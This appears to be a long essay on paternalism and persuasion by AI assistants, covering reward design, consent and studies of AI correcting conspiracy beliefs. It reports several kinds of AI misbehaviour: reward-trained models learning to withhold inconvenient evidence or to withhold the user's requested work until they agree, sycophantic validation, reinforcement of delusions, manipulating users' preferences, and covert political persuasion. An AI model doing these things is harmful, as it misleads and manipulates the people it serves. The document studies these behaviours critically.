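*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) rejects the idea that AI should guide people towards conclusions chosen for them. The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that nudging becomes much more dangerous when AI does it. A warning label on sugary drinks is the same for everyone, so people can discuss it and campaign against it. If an AI steers each person differently, people have no shared experience to object to together. At most, everyone might see a general notice that their assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus thinks would be about as useful as the cookie warnings on European websites.

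His deeper objection is that nudges can make it harder for societies to learn. Every nudge relies on somebody's assumptions about how the world works, and those can go out of date. In Koralus's example, when employers commonly promised a pension based on final salary, employees could safely accept what they were offered without much thought. This habit served them badly once pensions began to require individual planning. Enrolling people in a sensible fund by default may help them today, but it also gives them less practice at noticing when the fund stops being sensible. If people made most of their decisions through an AI with one set of assumptions built in, they would have fewer chances to discover that those assumptions were wrong. This is a reason to care about how people reach their beliefs even if the AI's guidance is currently excellent.

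The alternative is to ask questions. Koralus gives an example from introductory philosophy courses. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. You look at your watch at noon and it shows twelve, but unknown to you, it has stopped. Someone asks whether you know that it is noon. Most people say no, and many then give up their definition. Although someone else asked the question, they changed their minds by their own standards. Koralus calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means to do with questions). A judgement is in equilibrium if you would still hold it after considering the questions that matter to it. It doesn't have to survive every possible question. For example, you couldn't enjoy a dinner if you kept wondering whether there was a better one at another table.

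His model for an AI is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main difficulties with their views but doesn't try to convert them. A student may finish the course disagreeing with the tutor, or not knowing what the tutor thinks.

Koralus admits that asking questions doesn't guarantee any of this. A food-delivery app that asks "Have you seen what's most popular today?" exploits a hurried customer's fear of missing out and may lead them to order something they wouldn't have chosen on reflection. He therefore requires the AI to aim to help the person reach a stable view of their own, which he thinks it can do only if it is also seeking the truth. Marchal and colleagues describe current systems as pursuing accuracy mostly because training rewards it. If so, whether an AI questions people like a tutor or like the delivery app will depend largely on what its developers reward.

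Even a sincere tutor has more influence than the picture suggests because, as Koralus accepts, the tutor's own view guides which questions come up. An AI that thought the vaccine safe could ask the parent how many children fall ill in an ordinary week and never ask how the safety study was funded. Both are fair questions, but asking only one of them is an epistemic nudge, and the parent may be less likely to notice it than a one-sided answer. An assistant that questions people should therefore also be willing to state its own view when asked.

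*Position*, the 2026 paper on designing language models for people's well-being, addresses unwanted challenges by letting users choose among three modes. A *concierge* carries out requests, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with the user, and a *coach* challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user can overrule it or change modes. The proposal is mainly for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what will help them. It is attractive because someone who chooses a coach has consented in advance to some interference. *Position* acknowledges that some worries about paternalism remain, because the labels and the default setting can also steer people. Far more people will probably keep the default than read the descriptions.

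Of the three rules, questioning works worst for the quiz. Suppose the assistant asks, "Which city does the Australian parliament sit in?" It already knows the answer and wants the asker to reach it, so the question is an indirect correction. Most people who have just said "don't argue with me" would find it more irritating than being told "Canberra". They also can't reason their way to the answer, since the location of a capital is something one looks up. Questions work better when the person has the information needed to answer, as in the watch example, or when they need to decide something.

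The assistant could still reasonably ask, "Do you want me to check the facts in your message as well?" This lets the user decide, though it reveals that something may be wrong. With modes, "don't argue with me" looks like a request for the concierge, but a good concierge who knows that the restaurant is closed on Mondays tells the guest before booking a table. The concierge should therefore reply much as the correction rule requires, putting Canberra in the answer key and pointing this out in one sentence.

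### What each rule asks of training

The rules give more similar results for the quiz than their wording suggests, but developers would have to train for them in quite different ways. A reward can depend on the answer itself or on its effect on the asker's mind.

Under the informing rule, the model's reward should depend on its answer. A grader could check whether each statement is true and whether the answer includes everything relevant, without looking at what the reader came to believe. The grader should not also penalise the model whenever a reader's opinion changes, because that would favour answers that tell people nothing. The parent who interprets both items about the vaccine correctly, for example, should move from a credence of 0.5 to 0.67.

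With an answer-based reward, the model includes E2, the report of the sick children, because leaving it out makes the answer incomplete. A reward for the asker's final accuracy favors leaving E2 out when the parent would badly misread it and end up at 0.20, where the study alone would have left them at 0.80. Under Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward, disclosing E2 to such readers would average −1.15 across many cases with this evidence, against −0.69 for withholding it. The model can learn to withhold E2 without being instructed to, by trying both kinds of answer and receiving a higher reward for withholding. A good enough explanatory note would remove this incentive, so a reward for accurate beliefs leads to withholding mainly where explanation fails.

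Rewarding an assistant for changing people's minds also gives it a reason to keep pressing for as long as anyone disagrees, as the quiz example shows. Suppose that a one-sentence correction convinces 70 quiz-writers in 100, and that another 15 give in if the assistant refuses to hand over the quiz until they agree. If the reward depends on whether the asker ends up believing that Canberra is the capital, refusing earns more, with 85 successes instead of 70. If it depends on the reply, the single sentence earns full marks for the correction in all 100 cases, including the 30 where the asker remains unconvinced, and withholding the quiz loses marks, so the assistant can stop once it has made the correction.

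The correction rule is compatible with either reward, so its supporters need to specify which they mean. *HumanAgencyBench* uses the safer kind, because its scoring model evaluates only the reply, but it still warns developers not to train models to maximise the scores. One possible reason is that every paragraph in the test contains exactly one error, so a model trained on such paragraphs could learn to find an error in anything. The five-point penalty for calling a true statement false helps, but a training set would also need many paragraphs without errors.

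Rewards based only on the answer ignore whether the asker understood it. An answer that presents the vaccine report under an alarming headline and one that explains it clearly could get the same marks for accuracy and completeness, though one leaves the parent at 0.20 and the other at 0.67. An answer that buries both items among forty others could also get those marks. Developers can partly fix this by requiring a complete answer to include the background rate of illness. They could also test comprehension separately, by asking readers how many children fall ill in an ordinary week instead of whether they now think the vaccine is safe. A reader can pass this test and still distrust the vaccine, so pushing readers towards a conclusion wouldn't raise the model's score. But leaving out whatever was hard to understand would raise it, so developers would have to reject incomplete answers before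 measuring comprehension.

Questioning is the hardest of the three to train. *HumanAgencyBench* includes tests in which a user, typically a student, asks for guidance towards an answer and says they don't want the answer itself. The 25 models averaged only 33.5% on these tests. They typically explained in detail and then gave the answer, which the researchers suggest may come from training that rewards correct answers. Scoring replies for good questions would change this behaviour but also reward questions that accomplish nothing.

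*Position* therefore recommends looking at how things turn out later. Its example is someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A reply such as "They're probably just busy" is pleasant and not clearly wrong, but several weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. The paper proposes three methods, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping the person tolerate uncertainty. The second trains another model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations and prefers those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

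Regret does not reliably reveal hidden interference, though. A parent who never learns that the AI left out a report has nothing to regret, so a reward based on regret could encourage the AI to withhold evidence, just as a reward for accuracy can. A reward for clarity has the same weakness, because a question usually looks clearer when the awkward evidence is left out.

Koralus's idea of a judgement that survives further questions suggests a better measure, which is to reward beliefs that hold up when people meet the missing evidence. Suppose a neighbour later tells both parents about the sick children. The parent who saw only the study misreads the story, and their confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.20. The parent who read the report with a good explanation has already taken it into account and stays at 0.67. The reward would thus favour telling people about the evidence in the first place.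 Developers would have to follow up with volunteers and show them the strongest evidence on each side, including whatever the AI had reason to leave out. They would also have to score accuracy, since a quiz-writer who ignores every mention of Canberra will keep believing that Sydney is the capital.

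## What a person's expressed wishes settle

All three rules proposed for AI assistants had trouble with the quiz-writer's "don't argue with me". Some of that trouble arises because people use phrases like this to ask for different things. The quiz-writer may have guests arriving in ten minutes and not want to discuss capitals until they leave. Someone who has just failed a driving test and types "don't tell me what I did wrong" probably wants comfort. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister over money and types "just say I'm right" wants agreement. Someone who asks an AI not to mention the disease results in a genetic report, after thinking for a month about what it might contain, has made a considered refusal.

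These wishes don't bind an answerer equally. The person in a hurry is uninterested only until the hurry passes, and the quiz-writer would presumably want to hear about a mistake in the answer key. The learner driver's wish is mostly about timing, since the same person may want a list of faults before the next test. Someone who wants agreement is asking the answerer to say something, so the weight of that wish depends partly on what the answerer can honestly say. A considered refusal deserves the most weight, because the person is exercising personal sovereignty over a matter that mainly concerns them.

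An AI often can't tell from one sentence which of these a person means. It can ask the driver, "Do you want to go through the test, or just complain about it?" If asking would itself reveal something the person may not want to know, the AI can consider which mistake would be worse. Mistaking a considered refusal for impatience may lead it to tell someone about a disease they had chosen not to know about, which can't be undone. The opposite mistake leaves someone wrong about Australia a little longer. So the graver the information, the more readily an AI should assume that the person meant what they said.

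### What a refusal rules out

An AI may decline to affirm a falsehood, whatever the person wishes. If the quiz-writer types "confirm that it's Sydney", the AI can reply that it can't confirm that and carry on with the quiz. People's claim to run their own inquiries doesn't entitle them to other people's assertions, and refusing to say something false doesn't stop anyone from reading or thinking. The quiz-writer will probably guess that something is wrong, but the AI didn't decline in order to change their mind, so it lacks the intention that paternalism requires.

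Stating the truth once is harder to classify. Jackson's definition requires an interference to be significant. One sentence about a fatal disease can change the rest of someone's life, but one about Canberra is hardly significant. The AI may still correct the impatient quiz-writer if the quiz depends on it. Because the driver wants comfort, the AI should state the truth later. The person who quarrelled with their sister has asked for a verdict, so the AI may give an honest one, even if it can only say that it has heard one side. A considered refusal to hear the truth does rule out stating it, unless there is another reason to do so.

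If a person has expressed any of these wishes, the AI should not press the point by repeating it, adding more arguments, or making help conditional on agreement. A refusal would be worthless if it only made the AI try harder. Once a competent person has heard a claim and the main reason for it, repeating the claim adds pressure but no information.

### What going along costs

An AI that goes along with what a person believes can still change their beliefs, so agreeing is not clearly more respectful. The example-picking AI in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes individual users more confident, but Batista and Griffiths prove that it brings a population of rational users no closer to the truth on average.

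Both can happen in a simple case. Suppose 100 people can't decide between two rules, A and B, and half guess each. Examples of type x turn up 80% of the time under rule A and 20% under rule B, and the rest are type y. A sycophantic AI draws each person's example from the rule that person guessed. So 40 of the 50 who guessed A see x, 40 of the 50 who guessed B see y, and all 80 become 80% confident in their own guess. But across all 100 people, 50 have seen x and 50 have seen y, so average confidence in A is still 50%, whichever rule is true. If B is true and the AI had drawn every example from B, 80 people would have seen y, and average confidence in B would have risen to 68%.

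Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received new sequences from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose the sequences.

| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
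|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Confidence rose in both groups, although more than nine in ten people had the wrong rule. Fewer people found the rule with the chatbot that set out to contradict them than with the one that ignored their guesses, which suggests that an impartial sample may help more than deliberate contradiction. That comparison is less secure because each group had about a hundred people and more dropped out of the group whose guesses were ignored.

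The task was abstract and nothing depended on it, so the effect on political or personal beliefs may be larger or smaller. These participants also wanted to find the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI should override someone who asks for agreement. It does show that going along with a person can affect what they believe. An AI can be kind to the learner driver without picking out evidence that the examiner was unfair.

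### Consent given earlier

Suppose the quiz-writer told the same assistant in March, "Always tell me when I'm wrong." In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1976) based her account of when paternalism is justified on consent. An instruction given in advance looks like the clearest kind of consent, but the quiz-writer has now said the opposite.

*Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) discusses a real case with the same structure. Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope, and she told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't jump. On the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her, and she later said she was glad. Tom Dougherty has argued that a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, except when the person is "out of her mind", for instance with pain or fear. Sun thinks this exception is too generous, because fear is a good reason to withdraw consent. She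 wants high standards for giving consent and low ones for revoking it, since wrongly acting on someone's body is far worse than wrongly leaving it alone.

Sun limits her argument to serious matters involving the body and accepts that people can irrevocably give away property, so her claims about bodily integrity don't apply to a sentence about Canberra. She also argues that you might know everything about a dress and still be badly placed to promise to wear it in a year, because you don't know how you will have changed. That argument does apply here, since the quiz-writer couldn't know in March how a correction would feel tonight.

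For grave information, the later refusal should win, especially because a person can't unhear bad news. For small matters, the March instruction still carries some weight. People ask for correction in advance because they expect to resist it later, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. An AI can reasonably honour that request with one sentence of correction, but it should stop if the person refuses again. *Position* proposes a coach mode that works similarly.

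### The asker's own goals

An AI might also go ahead because the refusal conflicts with something the asker wants more. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI assists someone only if it helps them advance the plans and projects that matter to them, which distinguishes assistance from unjustified paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism* separates interference based on a judgment that a person is mistaken by their own standards from interference based on somebody else's standards. Putting Sydney in the answer key is a mistake by the quiz-writer's own standards.

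This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost any correction serves some goal that almost everyone has. The person who asked for a recipe without health warnings surely wants to be healthy, but they have already decided that dinner matters more tonight. An AI that cites their health is reopening that decision. The quiz-writer, by contrast, has never chosen between a correct quiz and being left alone, because they don't know that the two conflict. So the argument from goals works best when the person has stated the goal, or the task makes it obvious, and they lack the fact that reveals the conflict. The argument also counts against some interference. For example, withholding the vaccine report would defeat the goal that the parent stated by writing "Leave nothing out."

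### "You'll be glad I did it"

Expecting that a person will later be grateful is not enough to justify paternalism. Parents often defend piano lessons this way, and Gerald Dworkin thought the expectation of gratitude could justify parental paternalism. An AI could make the same prediction about a user it corrects. But *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a story about an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it, so if expected gratitude were enough, it could have justified breaking the child's legs.

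John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, after which the patient approves of both the new beliefs and the treatment. Asked why the patient will be glad, the psychiatrist can only answer, "Because I administered the treatment." That explains the approval but doesn't justify the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly, because everyone's values have causes, and a child who learns to love the piano may have excellent reasons for being glad of the lessons. Howard proposes comparing how the person would feel in all the relevant possible futures, including those in which nobody interfered.

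The comparison is particularly useful for persuasion. Suppose an AI persuades 100 parents that a vaccine is safe, and 90 are glad. If an equally skilful AI had persuaded them that it was dangerous, perhaps 90 would have been glad of that too. Their gladness is then no evidence of whether the AI led them towards the truth or away from it, because it is equally likely in both cases. The quiz-writer's likely reactions, by contrast, both support correcting the capital. They will probably be glad if the AI corrects it, and annoyed if it doesn't and a guest does.

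The imagined person must also know what the AI did, so it doesn't count if a parent is content but never hears about the missing report. Howard includes this requirement by counting only reasonable and adequately informed endorsement.

Correctly predicting that someone will be glad of something may not amount to having their permission. In an example from Sun, a patient having surgery on a broken nose refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway, and the patient loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. She is arguing against Eric Chwang, who holds that consenting to something amounts to not minding it, whether that attitude comes before or after. Sun replies that a patient might stop minding only after years of anger, which would hardly show that the surgeon acted well. An AI that tells someone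 something they didn't want to hear does a much smaller wrong, but being glad afterwards is still different from having agreed.

For AI, the problem extends to training. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. If doing nothing scores zero, the total for showing him conspiracy theories is also zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises his approval, measured by the values he holds at each step, will therefore convert him.

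Judging everything by Bob's original values prevents this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he began using the system, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often favoured doing nothing. No simple rule for choosing between the earlier and later person's approval seems to settle the matter.

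### What users approve of and what they regret

The largest study of how this works in practice suggests that people are more likely to regret messages they have sent than beliefs they have adopted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Language models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. Their ratings were within one step of human raters' on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard of agreement.

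Severe potential for distorting beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software. When the AI distorted beliefs, it mostly agreed with what users already thought and seldom invented facts. Typically the user asked for validation, received it, and built on it.

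The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, and found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values. People who had sent an AI's words to a partner or relative wrote things like "it wasn't me", while most of those who had adopted a false belief kept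 believing it.

A person's later approval is least informative about changes to their beliefs, which is where an epistemic paternalist would most like to rely on it. Someone who sends a message ending a relationship can see the consequences, but a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it. For the same reason, the ratings don't support simply pleasing users either. They also come from people who chose to leave feedback, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a more challenging reply.

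*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar gap between influence and approval. In its experiments, an AI that used personal context changed people's decisions without detectably changing their opinion of the AI, although they reported feeling more influenced. Asking users whether an answer swayed them might therefore reveal more about its influence than asking whether they liked it.

### Danger to others

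If the asker who hears instructions in a radio programme writes that they are going to wait for the presenter outside the studio, the presenter's safety becomes a reason for the AI to speak up. Speaking up for that reason isn't paternalism, because it protects someone else, and the asker's ban on mentioning doctors carries little weight when another person may be in danger. But the AI needs actual signs of danger. Most people with strange beliefs threaten nobody, and an AI that treated every such belief as a threat would be using public safety as an excuse to manage the believer.

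### When judgement is impaired

If no one is under threat, the radio case depends on whether the asker is competent to refuse. Researchers have only recently begun to study such conversations closely. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) traces the idea of "AI psychosis" to a 2023 paper by Østergaard and describes a literature of mainly case reports, reviews and conceptual work. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes the case of a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum, with no earlier psychiatric incidents, who developed grandiose delusions during a period of severe sleep loss and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. In another case, a mother reported that a chatbot had told her son to stop taking his prescribed medication.

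*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had experienced delusions linked to chatbots, and found that the chatbot had often encouraged the delusions or helped create them. That doesn't show how many would have become ill anyway, since people who are becoming unwell may also talk to chatbots more. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) leaves open which causes which, and notes that nobody yet understands the scale of the problem well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people.

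Models' responses have varied considerably. In the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters saw GPT-4o reinforce delusions and make claims about its own consciousness. GPT-5 was better at challenging false claims, but one rater noted that it often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that the model failed to challenge irrational beliefs in a test where a psychiatrist and a psychologist played patients.

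OpenAI changed its rules for models in October 2025. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, summarised the new guidance as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs. In a sample reply that OpenAI published to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model acknowledges the user's fear, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidance 92% of the time, up from 27%. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

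Most of that approach needs no paternalistic justification. The AI can decline to search the radio transcript for a code, say once that it sees no sign of a message, and take the listener's fear seriously. But unlike the user in OpenAI's example, who forbade nothing, the radio listener has forbidden any mention of doctors. Soft paternalism helps justify mentioning them anyway, because the ban may come from the illness. The AI might write, "I know you asked me not to bring up doctors. You've slept badly for three weeks, and I think it's worth seeing one."

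*The Duty Against Paternalism* would object even to this. It argues that people's freedom deserves protection even when their choices are defective, and that others should intervene only with their consent. That is a useful warning against taking over someone's affairs, but here the AI would only say a sentence, which the listener can ignore, and the possible benefit is large. Sun's view is more helpful. She describes a family who commit a suicidal relative to hospital, as the relative once asked, even though the relative now begs them not to. She thinks they act rightly and that their feeling of guilt is still appropriate. An impaired refusal can be overridden and still matter, which is why the AI should acknowledge the ban before breaking it.

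The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* suggests that if you stop someone with impaired judgement from crossing an unsafe bridge and they condemn you for it, stopping them was still justified, provided you didn't know they would object, but any further interference is wrong. The radio listener's ban makes it harder for the AI to claim it didn't know they would object, though it can't know whether they would repeat the ban after a week of proper sleep. On this view, it seems defensible for the AI to mention a doctor once, but not in every reply. If the listener stops eating or talks about suicide, the AI has a new reason to speak. Sharma and colleagues, who generally want AI to leave people to find their own values, also put immediate safety first in an acute crisis.

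Soft paternalism becomes a pretext when people are judged incompetent for little more than disagreeing. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of users show such signs, which is OpenAI's rate, the detector would correctly flag 63 people out of 100,000 and wrongly flag 999. An AI that stopped respecting refusals from everyone flagged would override the refusals of about 16 wrongly flagged people for each person correctly flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives. These do little harm if the AI only asks a gentle question about sleep, but much more if it starts to filter the user's evidence.

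The AI therefore needs signs of impairment other than the belief and the refusal, such as lost sleep, mounting fear or a sudden break with family. Even good evidence of impairment applies only to the matters the impairment affects. Someone who is wrong about the radio may still be capable of choosing a pension, and the AI should take their instructions about pensions as seriously as before. Secrecy is still a bad idea when someone is impaired. If the AI quietly cut the suggestive lines from the transcript and the listener compared it with the recording, they would have proof that someone really was tampering with their messages.

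## Whether open correction works without hidden steering

People sometimes discover that someone has hidden evidence from them, so anyone who wants an AI to hide it needs to show that openness works badly. The usual argument is that stubborn errors don't respond to evidence. Many psychologists, for example, have argued that facts can't shift belief in conspiracy theories because it gives people certainty, security or a feeling of being unusual. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument from overconfidence depends on a similar claim, because people who never look for corrections might still accept one that an AI showed them. Researchers have now tested this claim on thousands of people.

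### Arguing with conspiracy believers

The best-known test, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About 60% then argued with the model for three rounds, which took eight minutes on average. The researchers had instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" people to give up the theory and had given it each person's reasons for believing it. The other participants talked to the model about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

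Belief fell by about 20% on average among people who argued with the model, and hardly changed among the others. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. Belief among people in the first study had not risen again when the researchers contacted them ten days and two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments.

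This is strong evidence against the idea that conspiracy believers ignore facts. But in the first study, only 27% of the people who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory at least as likely as not. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the model reduced belief by only about 6 points. Defenders of hidden steering could reasonably reply that they had these strongly committed believers in mind.

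Later trials have mostly confirmed the result, though often with smaller effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice also weakened.

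An AI may also have to correct people when there is little evidence to give them, and it can apparently do this effectively by saying that nobody knows yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Arguing with the model reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than reading a fixed list of the known facts. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model spent more of its time pointing this out and asking people what would change their minds.

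The evidence on later effects is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had argued with the model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church.

### What carries the effect

Open argument might work only because people think the AI is neutral, or because it wears them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested such explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. For another, they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. Other groups received replies about half as long, a conversation described as a debate, or a single message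 written for each person instead of a conversation. The AI still changed people's minds in all of these conditions. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

The result for disclosure matters most here, because participants in the 2024 experiment believed they were talking to a neutral AI. If the effect had depended on that belief, developers would have had a reason to hide what the AI was trying to do. The researchers designed the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, though, so they could have missed a smaller reduction from disclosure.

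These results also strengthen the case for the informing rule for AI assistants. An assistant that follows OpenAI's old default and doesn't try to change anyone's mind may correct about as many errors as one that tries to persuade, provided it supplies the relevant facts. An AI also doesn't seem to need the barrage of arguments that Tsai objects to. The facts probably do have to address the person's own reasons, which would help explain why a single tailored message held up well in one experiment while a fixed list did badly in another. A parent who has cited two stories about sick children, for example, needs an answer to those stories, and a general leaflet on vaccine safety may not help much.

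### Hiding who is speaking

An AI could argue openly but conceal that it is an AI. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and found no significant difference in how much belief fell. Among those told it was an expert, 45% later wrote about the "expert" in ways that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

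Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of the vaccine. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told others it was a journalist, a communication student or a social worker in training, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew it was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person.

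This is the best evidence in these trials that concealment helps, and it concerns health, where the case for paternalism is usually strongest. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more trusting sample. With the human label, 18% of people fell below the midpoint, compared with 12% with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the participants had also agreed in advance to studies that might deceive them, unlike ordinary users. And the model openly argued its case to both groups, so the experiment supports hiding evidence less than it supports lying about the speaker, which few defenders of epistemic paternalism would want to rest their case on.

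Open correction still works when people distrust the AI, but less well. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the correction's effect on their beliefs by 28%. People who read it wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

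That last result is a reason to doubt that hidden steering is a harmless supplement to open correction. If a warning on a screen has this effect, proof that an AI had secretly managed the evidence people saw would presumably have a larger one.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

Koralus would prefer an AI that questions people to one that argues with them. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a similar approach in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemology means discussing with people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable their method was, without debating whether the belief is true. The study included 2,036 Americans and focused on those who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory at 6 or more out of 10. One group talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and then their doubts, but gave no new facts.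 A second group wrote their doubts in a text box, and a third wrote their reasons for believing.

Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot did no better than the text box. The study also had no group that did nothing, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time. Among the third of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, none of the methods had a significant effect.

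One group wrote down their doubts about ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their confidence fell about as much as that of the conspiracy believers. Questions may therefore make people less sure of whatever they believe, which improves accuracy only if they were already too confident. Someone who correctly believes that a vaccine is safe could come away from such a conversation worse informed. Koralus wants well-founded beliefs to survive questioning, but an AI that supplies no facts does little to help people tell which of their beliefs are well founded.

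However, a chatbot can combine questions with facts. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment on political attitudes in which one version of a chatbot asked reflective questions while using the same facts and claims as the other versions. Across the versions, people moved roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view.

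### Covert argument in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the most direct evidence on hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

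Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Nine trials of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite.

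The covert chatbot mostly failed because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the subject did come up, the sentences mentioning it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't fully explain the failure. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

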